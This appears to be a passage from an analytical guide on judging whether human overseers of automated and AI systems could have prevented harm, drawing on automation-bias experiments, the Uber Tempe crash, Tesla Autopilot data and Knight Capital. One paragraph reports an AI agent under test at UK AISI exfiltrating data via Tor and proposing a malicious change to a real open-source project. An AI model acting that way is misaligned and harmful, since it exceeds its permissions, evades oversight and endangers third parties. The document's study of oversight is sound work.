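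Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case as unusual. They missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how common cancer was in each setting, though they acknowledge that the settings differed in other ways.

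These findings suggest that a result of 60% in a re-review overstates what careful pharmacists would catch at work. A low count is therefore more informative than a high one, because if alert reviewers who meet errors unusually often still miss this one, busy colleagues would probably miss it too. But the bias can also run the other way. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists re-read mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, and their overall performance had been significantly better in the clinic. Perhaps people try harder when a real patient depends on them. An investigator therefore cannot correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

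The best remedy is to keep reviewers from knowing that they are in a test, but this is hard to arrange after an accident. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, call this the "sub-rosa" approach and point out that hospital systems generally do not allow staff to store false patient details. Someone may also have to be available by phone in case the reviewer wants to discuss the invented patient. Robinson and Mehta also describe two easier methods. In both, an intermediary hides the disputed scan in a small set and tells the expert that at least one scan in the set is the subject of a lawsuit. The expert then either reads each scan afresh or judges the original radiologist's report on it. Robinson and Mehta run a company that offers such reviews, so they have an interest in recommending them. Judging the report is closer to an overseer's job, since an overseer also starts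 from someone else's answer. However, asking whether a report met the standard of care may produce a different result from asking whether to approve it.

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by testing its reviewers before anything goes wrong. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) urges executives who rely on human oversight to plant known errors in the work and measure how often reviewers catch them. This avoids having to reconstruct normal conditions later, but the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the one that eventually hurts somebody.

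### When looking would not have been enough

Even if almost nobody in a re-review catches the error, a careful overseer might have prevented the harm by running a check, asking a second person or refusing to approve something they could not judge. An investigator should add such a step to the comparison only if the role or ordinary care called for it, given what the overseer knew at the time. The step must also have been available and able to expose this particular error.

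For example, Wang and colleagues asked four radiologists to tell real chest X-rays from AI-generated ones. The radiologists recognised only 30.2% of the fakes that OpenAI's image model made from real, normal X-rays, even though they were looking for fakes. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake. They did better when they saw a missed fake next to the corresponding real image, but a radiologist at work doesn't have that image. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) recommends attaching a cryptographic signature, a code that shows where an image came from, when a technologist takes the X-ray. If a hospital uses signatures and requires radiologists to verify them, skipping that check is a lapse that could have mattered, even if nobody could have recognised the fake by eye. If a hospital doesn't use signatures, the counterfactual comparison should not include a signature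 check, because nobody could have made one.

A check can also be available but unlikely to help. Subelack and colleagues ran an AI system that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. It gave a score of at least 50 to 51.4% of the 37 cancers that the radiologists thought someone might have missed, 13.4% of the 82 in which the radiologists saw nothing, and 13.4% of women without breast cancer. At that threshold, the score would have flagged the 82 cancers no more often than it flags healthy women, although Subelack and colleagues regard the result for those cancers as a sign that the system could help where people see nothing. A radiologist who neglected to run this check on one of the 82 would probably have learned very little from it.

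Local practice determines whether the comparison should include a second person. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram in many European countries, while one reader is the norm in the United States. If the rules required two readers and only one looked, the investigator should run the re-review with pairs. Pairs may identify only a few more missed cancers than individuals do. In the Norwegian study, blinded pairs classified 54 of the 231 cancers as missed, and blinded individuals classified 46.

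Refusing to approve is different because it works without anyone recognising the error. If nothing distinguished the harmful order from the rest, the investigator has to ask whether a careful pharmacist would have refused *all* orders like it. A careful pharmacist may well have refused every order with a pending kidney result. A careful overseer who must approve an AI agent's actions faster than anyone can read them might also refuse them all, knowing that they cannot judge any of them. The investigator then has to work out what would have happened after the refusal. If the hospital would have passed the order to a colleague who could see no more than the first pharmacist, the patient would probably still have received the drug.

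## How often attentive reviewers catch machine errors

Once an investigator knows that the pharmacist could have seen the error, the next question is whether a pharmacist doing the job properly would have noticed it. Investigators can test this for a particular error with a blind re-review, but that takes time and willing reviewers. They can also draw on experiments in which researchers put errors into a machine's output and counted how many people caught them. Catch rates in these experiments range from under a tenth to three-quarters, so the estimate depends heavily on which experiment resembles the case.

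### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the closest parallels to the pharmacist, a trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and for the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

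The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice on half of their cases scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the second group's cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its top diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

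Probably even fewer than 62% of the physicians noticed an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Those who ignored its advice could reach the right diagnosis without noticing an error. If they were right 90.5% of the time, those who consulted it were right on about half of the flawed cases.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

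Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice. To measure the harm done by bad advice, we also need to know what the same person would have said without any. In another study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's opinion on whether a ligament had ruptured and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes with its help, and in 132 of them (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it.

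The 45.5% figure is a share of the remaining mistakes, not a catch rate. It is high partly because the AI had already corrected 833 other mistakes. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about 67% of those. Without the AI, they had been right on about 77% of the same readings, so its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. None of the 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed believed that the AI had misled them, so an overseer's sincere statement that "the AI didn't influence me" is weak evidence.

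An overseer who monitors a system may also have to notice when it stops being reliable. Neely summarises a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* (November 2026) in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Every AI answer in the last stage was wrong, so the physicians overcame roughly 58% of the errors in that stage. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

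Some of these physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but this did not help. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The sound and the picture also contradicted each other in that stage, so some mistakes may have come from confusion rather than trust in the AI. Still, if a patient was harmed after a pharmacist skipped a hospital's rule to work out the dose before looking at the AI's, we could not assume that following the rule would have prevented the harm.

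Reviewers do much better when they have something to check the output against. The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who reviews a dictated note may have the recording or a memory of the visit. Even then, omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

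Psychologists studied these problems long before language models existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that grew out of research in aviation and healthcare. It covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow an inappropriate recommendation. The pharmacist who approves a wrong dose makes a commission error, and a monitoring overseer who assumes all is well because no alarm sounded makes an omission error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the wider concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation". She pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

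### People who oversee AI agents

Many organisations that use AI agents rely on people to check the agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people fix errors in code written by a coding agent. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

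Few of the failures happened because participants did no extra checking. They went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 attempts, but much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 40 attempts, participants examined risks specific to the task. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 of those, understood the evidence in 30, and fixed the code in 26. Two other attempts succeeded in different ways.

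Activity logs can therefore mislead an investigator, because an overseer may have run several tests that could not have exposed the error. Confidence is no better a guide, since participants rated theirs at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they failed to fix the defect.

The outcome of the preceding task may matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests a single success can be enough to restore misplaced trust.

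In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge a web-browsing agent's answers to questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so some may have been harder. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

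The researchers then built an improved checklist and tested it on 12 other people. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the new display and the same number with the ordinary one. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The new display did help people find errors faster, which could matter when time is short.

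### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

A reviewer who rejects every output catches every error, so a high catch rate alone does not show that someone reviews well. Researchers therefore count both hits (faulty outputs the reviewer stops) and false alarms (sound outputs the reviewer stops).

Suppose the hospital's AI system writes 1,000 orders, of which 10 are faulty. A pharmacist who catches 60% of faulty orders and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones will stop 6 of the faulty orders and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. About one stop in nine is justified, and four faulty orders still reach patients.

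The pharmacist could catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but would then stop more sound orders too. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Each order arouses some degree of suspicion, faulty orders arouse more on average, and the pharmacist stops any order that exceeds a personal threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows one bell curve for sound orders and another of the same width for faulty ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, written d′, measures how well the pharmacist can tell them apart:

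d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this pharmacist, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same, which lets us calculate what the same pharmacist would do with other thresholds:

| Policy | Faulty orders stopped (of 10) | Sound orders stopped (of 990) |
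|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 |
| High threshold (1% false alarms) | 3.3 | 10 |
| Threshold in the example (5%) | 6 | 50 |
| Low threshold (20%) | 8.5 | 198 |
| Veto everything | 10 | 990 |

Two groups with different catch rates may therefore be equally skilled. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught more wrong answers with citations than with the flowchart, but they also failed to accept 17% of the right ones, compared with 8% with the flowchart. The values of d′ are about 1.0 and 1.1, so the citations may have made people warier without making them better at telling right from wrong. With the checklist, people caught the most errors and accepted every right answer, which a change of threshold cannot explain.

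Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people override algorithmic advice even after being told that it is more accurate than they are, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A 2024 paper by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues states its conclusion in its title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. The clinicians who read the knee scans tended instead to trust the AI too much. When it was right, they ended up with a wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

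### The overseer who vetoes everything

An overseer who vetoed every order would have stopped the harmful one, along with 990 sound ones. To avoid using that overseer as the comparison, the investigator must choose a policy that the real overseer could have followed on every order without knowing which ones were faulty. One such policy is to check kidney function whenever the drug leaves the body through the kidneys. "Stop this order" doesn't qualify, because the overseer could have singled out that order only in hindsight. The investigator then tests the policy by applying it to the whole queue and working out what else it would have stopped and how much work it would have created.

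For example, if the pharmacist had used the low threshold in the table, they would have caught about 2.5 more faulty orders and stopped about 148 more sound ones, or roughly 58 unnecessary stops for each extra error caught. The policy is worth following only if a missed error does at least 58 times as much damage as an unnecessary stop. That could easily be true if a stop takes a five-minute telephone call and a missed error can ruin someone's kidneys. But 148 five-minute calls take more than 12 hours. If the pharmacist was working alone on an eight-hour shift, they could not have followed the policy even if it was worth following, and anyone who judged them against it would be blaming them for the hospital's staffing.

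A system's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Rejecting everything is sometimes the right policy. In the last stage of the heart-sound study, a physician who ignored the AI entirely would have done better than one who trusted it. But an overseer can act only on the evidence available at the time, and the physician first needed a reason to think the system had failed. If three absurd doses had come through in the previous hour, a careful pharmacist might have stopped the whole queue and called for help. The investigator can then include a policy of rejecting everything in the comparison, starting when the evidence justified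 it. If that policy would have been justified from the first day, the more useful comparison is with a hospital that had never switched the system on.

### What a group's catch rate reveals about one case

An average catch rate can be a very poor guide to how often reviewers catch a particular error. In the coding study, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects overall, but 75% of those in the refund task and only 8% in another. The researchers had not anticipated this difference when they piloted the tasks. If the people who design an experiment cannot tell which errors will be hard to catch, an investigator is unlikely to be able to tell from a single error after the fact. The most relevant evidence is a catch rate for the same error, or for one that a reviewer would have to find in the same way.

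Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An investigator should therefore match reviewers to the overseer on knowledge of the work itself, and shouldn't assume that a pharmacist who has used the AI system for years catches more of its mistakes than one who is new to it.

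Even a well-matched rate can mean two things. If 60% of comparable pharmacists catch an error, perhaps six in ten would always catch it and the other four never would, because they do not know the drug. Then there is a definite answer to whether our pharmacist would have caught it, and the investigator might find it by asking what the pharmacist knows about the drug. Or perhaps every pharmacist would catch it 60% of the time, in which case no fact about the pharmacist would give a more definite answer than 60%.

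Separating these possibilities requires testing each reviewer more than once. In the coding study, 35 people had results for two silent defects. Sixteen fixed exactly one, and the totals imply that six fixed both and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had had the same 39% chance each time, we would expect about 17 to fix one, five to fix both and 13 to fix neither. Fixing one defect therefore did very little to predict fixing the other. But the two defects were different and the numbers are small, so lasting differences between people could still exist.

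The rate should also come from people who did what the role required. In the coding study, participants fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts (65%) when they examined the risks specific to a task, and in two of 31 (6%) when they did not. Making the second group check properly might not have raised its rate to 65%, because those who did check properly may have been better programmers or had easier defects. Similarly, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but five more minutes might not have helped the people who missed them. Part of the difference may be the time needed to fix a defect after finding it.

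Random assignment avoids this problem. The heart-sound study was randomised, so its disappointing result for forming a view first is more informative than a comparison between people who chose to be careful and people who did not. A hospital could do the same with a re-review by choosing at random which pharmacists must open the full record. The difference between the two groups' catch rates would estimate the effect of opening the record.

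The experiments also differ from ordinary work. Planted errors affected half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Most systems in daily use make mistakes far less often, and rare errors are easier to miss. On the other hand, a participant in the coding study said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it is difficult to prove that automation bias influenced a particular decision, partly because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased outcome. The researchers in the knee study knew the correct diagnosis and what each clinician had said without the AI. After the patient's injury, an investigator may know the correct dose but will not know what this pharmacist would have prescribed unaided. However, the but-for test gives the same answer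 whether the pharmacist left the record unopened because of misplaced trust, tiredness or haste.

### When a predictable failure of attention is a lapse

If four in ten careful pharmacists would miss an error, a pharmacist who misses it has not necessarily failed to do what the role required. Much depends on whether the role required an action or a result. A pharmacist with enough time can open the record for every order, so leaving it unopened is a lapse even if half the department does the same. A pharmacist who reads the record but overlooks the kidney result has lapsed only if the role also required noticing such a result, and it is hard to require what careful people often cannot do. Missing the defect that 75% of programmers fixed might count as a lapse, but missing the one that 8% fixed should not.

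Some roles require continuous alertness, which is partly an action and partly a result. The US health agency AHRQ notes that human review of AI depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also treats vigilance as unreliable and suggests ways to design systems that support it. If nobody could have stayed alert for a whole shift of near-perfect output, an imagined overseer who did so is an ideal one, and a real reviewer who falls short of that standard has not lapsed.

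Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal under which human judgement protects patients only if clinicians know the system and have time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. Suppose a hospital allowed a pharmacist ten seconds for each order, but reading a record takes a minute. The pharmacist could not have read every record, whatever the written rules required. The investigator should then vary the workload as well as the pharmacist's conduct, and ask whether the patient would have escaped harm if the hospital had allowed a minute per order. The answer may be yes even if the pharmacist could have done nothing different at the pace the hospital set.

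A warning about automation bias is weak evidence on its own that an overseer could have resisted the bias. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the researchers in the knee study told clinicians beforehand not to rely completely on the AI, yet wrong advice misled people in both groups. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places this duty on the provider, although psychological research also finds causes of the bias in the individual and the organisation.

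A predictable lapse can also count against the overseer, because people can take precautions against a failure they foresee. A pharmacist who knows that they stop reading records towards the end of a shift could ask for a break or a second reader, or report that the queue is too fast. If the role required such a report, the lapse was the failure to make it, and the investigator has to ask what the hospital would have done if it had received one. If managers had already ignored three complaints about the queue, a fourth would probably not have protected the patient.

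## Whether there was time and a working way to stop the harm

An overseer who would have noticed the error might still have been too late to prevent the harm, or might have used a stop control that didn't work. Investigators can often use logs and equipment tests to establish whether there was enough time and whether the control worked, with more certainty than they can establish what a careful person would have noticed.

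### Working out the time window

The time window runs from the first moment a person could have noticed the problem to the last moment when acting would have helped. The investigator finds the end of the window by working backwards from the harm, because most actions take time to have an effect. The overseer has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the window closes.

In one version of the pharmacy example, software sends each order to the nurse unless the pharmacist blocks it. Suppose an order appears on the pharmacist's screen at 9:00 and reaches the nurse at 9:10, and the nurse gives the drug at once. The laboratory enters the kidney result at 9:04, and a block takes one minute to reach the ward, so the pharmacist has from 9:04 to 9:09 to act on the result. If a careful pharmacist needs two minutes to notice it, one minute to work out that the dose is too high and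 a few seconds to block the order, there are nearly two minutes to spare. But if the hospital also makes pharmacists speak to the prescribing doctor before they block anything, and that takes four minutes, the block arrives after the patient has been given the drug.

The time each step takes can vary a lot, which a single figure doesn't show. If some careful pharmacists notice a new result within a minute and others take five, only some would have been in time. The investigator then has to estimate the catch rate again, counting only catches made before the deadline.

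An overseer whose approval is required has no deadline for intervening before giving it, because the process waits for approval. The overseer may still be able to prevent the harm afterwards. For example, a pharmacist who approved a drug order and then had second thoughts could phone the ward at any time until the nurse gave the drug.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She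 began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB thought even an attentive operator might not have seen her then, because the car was finishing a curve and drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their lane. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her. From then on she would have been in an attentive driver's normal field of view, with streetlights on the road and nothing blocking the view.

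The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g. The NTSB calculated that it would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop. It said an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve or within 3.5 seconds after the sensors first detected her. It rounded this to "2 to 4 seconds" in which to detect her and start to respond, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

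These limits seem to come from subtracting the whole stopping time from the time available: 5.6 − 2.1 is 3.5, and 3.9 − 2.1 is 1.8, close to the published 1.9. That subtracts too much. A braking car takes longer to reach a given spot than one that keeps its speed, so the Uber car did not need to be at a standstill by the moment of the original impact. It only needed to stop before it reached Herzberg. The calculation therefore has to use distance:

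- speed: 44 mph = 64.5 feet per second
- deceleration: 0.92 × 32.2 = 29.6 feet per second, each second
- stopping time: 64.5 / 29.6 = 2.2 seconds
- stopping distance: 64.5² / (2 × 29.6) = 70 feet
- time to cover 70 feet without braking: 70 / 64.5 = 1.1 seconds

The operator could thus have started to brake as late as 1.1 seconds before the original impact, which is half the stopping time. She therefore had about 2.8 seconds to start braking after the end of the curve, or 4.5 seconds after the first detection. The NTSB's distances of 243 and 350 feet give slightly shorter times of 2.7 and 4.3 seconds, partly because the car was slowing for a planned turn. If she had braked less sharply, at 0.7 g, she would have had about 2.5 seconds from the end of the curve. The NTSB's conclusion still holds after the correction, since the operator had more time than the NTSB said.

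The method matters more if the chance to act comes later, as it did in the police investigation. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reports that, according to the detectives, 85% of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet. The car, traveling at 44 mph, was then 2.2 seconds away from her.

| Where the window opens | Seconds before impact | Left to notice and react, subtracting the full stopping time | Left to notice and react, by distance |
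|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect Herzberg | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Car leaves the curve | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Car is 143 feet away | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

With the police's starting point, the first method implies that nobody could have stopped the car. The second leaves only 1.1 seconds to see a figure in dark clothes, realize that the car will not brake, and brake.

The car could have missed Herzberg without stopping. She had almost crossed its path, so it only had to arrive a little later. The police calculated that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed only 2.1 feet to get clear. They put the car's speed at about 40 mph, and their result roughly matches a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.92 g. On those figures, the car would still have been doing about 9 mph when it reached the point of impact, and she would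 have left its path about a tenth of a second earlier. By the same calculation, a driver who took 1.7 seconds to react would have hit her at about 20 mph. She might well have survived that, but the police's conclusion that the collision was "avoidable" depends on a very small margin.

The Los Angeles Times article *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* gives a more generous estimate from the same police report, in which an attentive operator who reacted at 143 feet could have stopped about 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. Stopping within about 100 feet at 44 mph leaves only half a second between seeing her and braking. The estimate makes more sense if the operator had already noticed her by the 143-foot point.

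A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, is better evidence that slowing down would have been enough. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated what that system would have done for 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction, and found that it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but that affects only when the braking starts. An operator who had braked in the same way at the same moment would have had 2.5 seconds from the end of the curve to notice and react.

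All these calculations are based on an ordinary attentive driver, but the operator was supervising a car that was supposed to brake for itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. An attentive operator might have seen Herzberg and waited a second for the car to slow down, leaving only 1.8 of the 2.8 seconds after the curve. But Uber also told operators to keep a foot hovering over the brake, which should have made them quicker than most drivers. It seems likely that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg's life. The case for this is strong if she was visible from the end of the curve, and considerably weaker if she only became visible at 143 feet.

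Investigators had understandable reasons to disagree about that starting point. The dashboard video shows Herzberg only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the video suggests. In one test, a police officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew somebody would be there, so the test is better evidence of how well lit the road was than of when an unwarned driver would have noticed Herzberg.

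### How long the hazard was visible in Autopilot crashes

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, measured the same kind of interval in crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 143 of the crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 that NHTSA studied in detail, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, investigators had enough data to work out how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard.

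| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. The regulator concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes and that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023.

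The times in the table run up to the impact, so they are longer than the time windows. A car at 70 mph that can brake as hard as the Uber car has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. Five seconds of visibility therefore leaves the driver 3.3 seconds to notice and react, while two seconds leaves 0.3. Most of the 59 crashes look avoidable on this basis. The 42 crashes in the two-to-five-second range are a mixture of avoidable and unavoidable ones, and an investigator would need the speed and exact time for each to tell them apart. The regulator points out that prompt action can make a crash less severe even when a driver has under two seconds.

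A person may also see something before they can tell that it is dangerous. A truck waiting at a junction may be in view for ten seconds but become a hazard only when it pulls out. In July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died. The regulator judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Anyone checking that judgment would want to know when the truck began to turn, as well as when it came into view.

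The regulator also looked at what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Most of these drivers were probably not watching the road, but the braking record would be the same for a driver who watched the hazard approach and trusted Autopilot to handle it.

The review includes only crashes, so it cannot show how often attentive drivers avoid them in similar situations. A driver who had ten seconds and used them to avoid a crash is not in the table. The figures are most useful for examining individual crashes. They do not show how much time Autopilot drivers usually have, and 59 out of 109 does not mean there is a 54% chance that attention would have prevented some other crash.

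### When the harm grows

In a collision, nearly all the harm happens in an instant. Other harms build up over time, so a late intervention can still prevent part of them. If a drug accumulates in a patient's blood over several days, a pharmacist who notices the error after the second dose can still prevent the third. In such cases, the investigator should estimate the harm due to the lapse in oversight by taking the harm that had built up when someone actually stopped the process and subtracting the harm that would have built up before an attentive overseer stopped it.

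Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a fault in its order router, which was ordinary automated software, not AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a technician who copied new code to only seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that activated it. The old function had once stopped sending orders when a customer's request was complete, but engineers had since moved the part that kept count, so it kept buying and selling indefinitely. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

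If the loss had grown evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router after 15 minutes would have limited it to roughly $153 million and prevented the other $307 million. But the loss did not grow evenly, because Knight's staff made things worse while trying to help. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The loss therefore probably grew faster later on, in which case disconnecting the router after 15 minutes would have prevented more than $307 million.

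An investigator also cannot assume that an attentive overseer would have done the right thing. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, and they tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, another careful person might well have tried to fix it too.

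Knight could have avoided the whole loss by acting before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. Anyone who understood the first email had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. If reading them was part of somebody's job, that person had a realistic chance to act from 8:01, and failing to read them might have cost the entire $460 million, provided that a reader would have traced the message to the eighth server in time. If it was nobody's job, the people on duty had a realistic chance to act only from 9:30, and the company's failure to assign the job is a separate lapse.

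The overseer's role made a similar difference in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI says that on the morning of 28 July 2026 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they stopped all related tests. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July, with 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges, but caused no known real-world harm. Someone whose role was to respond to alerts could first have acted on 28 July, while someone whose role was to watch the agents could have had the chance to act three days earlier.

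### When nobody could have reacted in time

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. A person could have stopped the stream of trades, but each trade happened far too fast for anyone to review it or react, so an overseer's inattention made no difference to any particular trade. The same is true of an AI agent that deletes a database with one command.

In these cases the investigator should instead apply the test to earlier decisions, made when people had time to think, about the system's limits, permissions and operating environment.

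Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second over 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid interrupting normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

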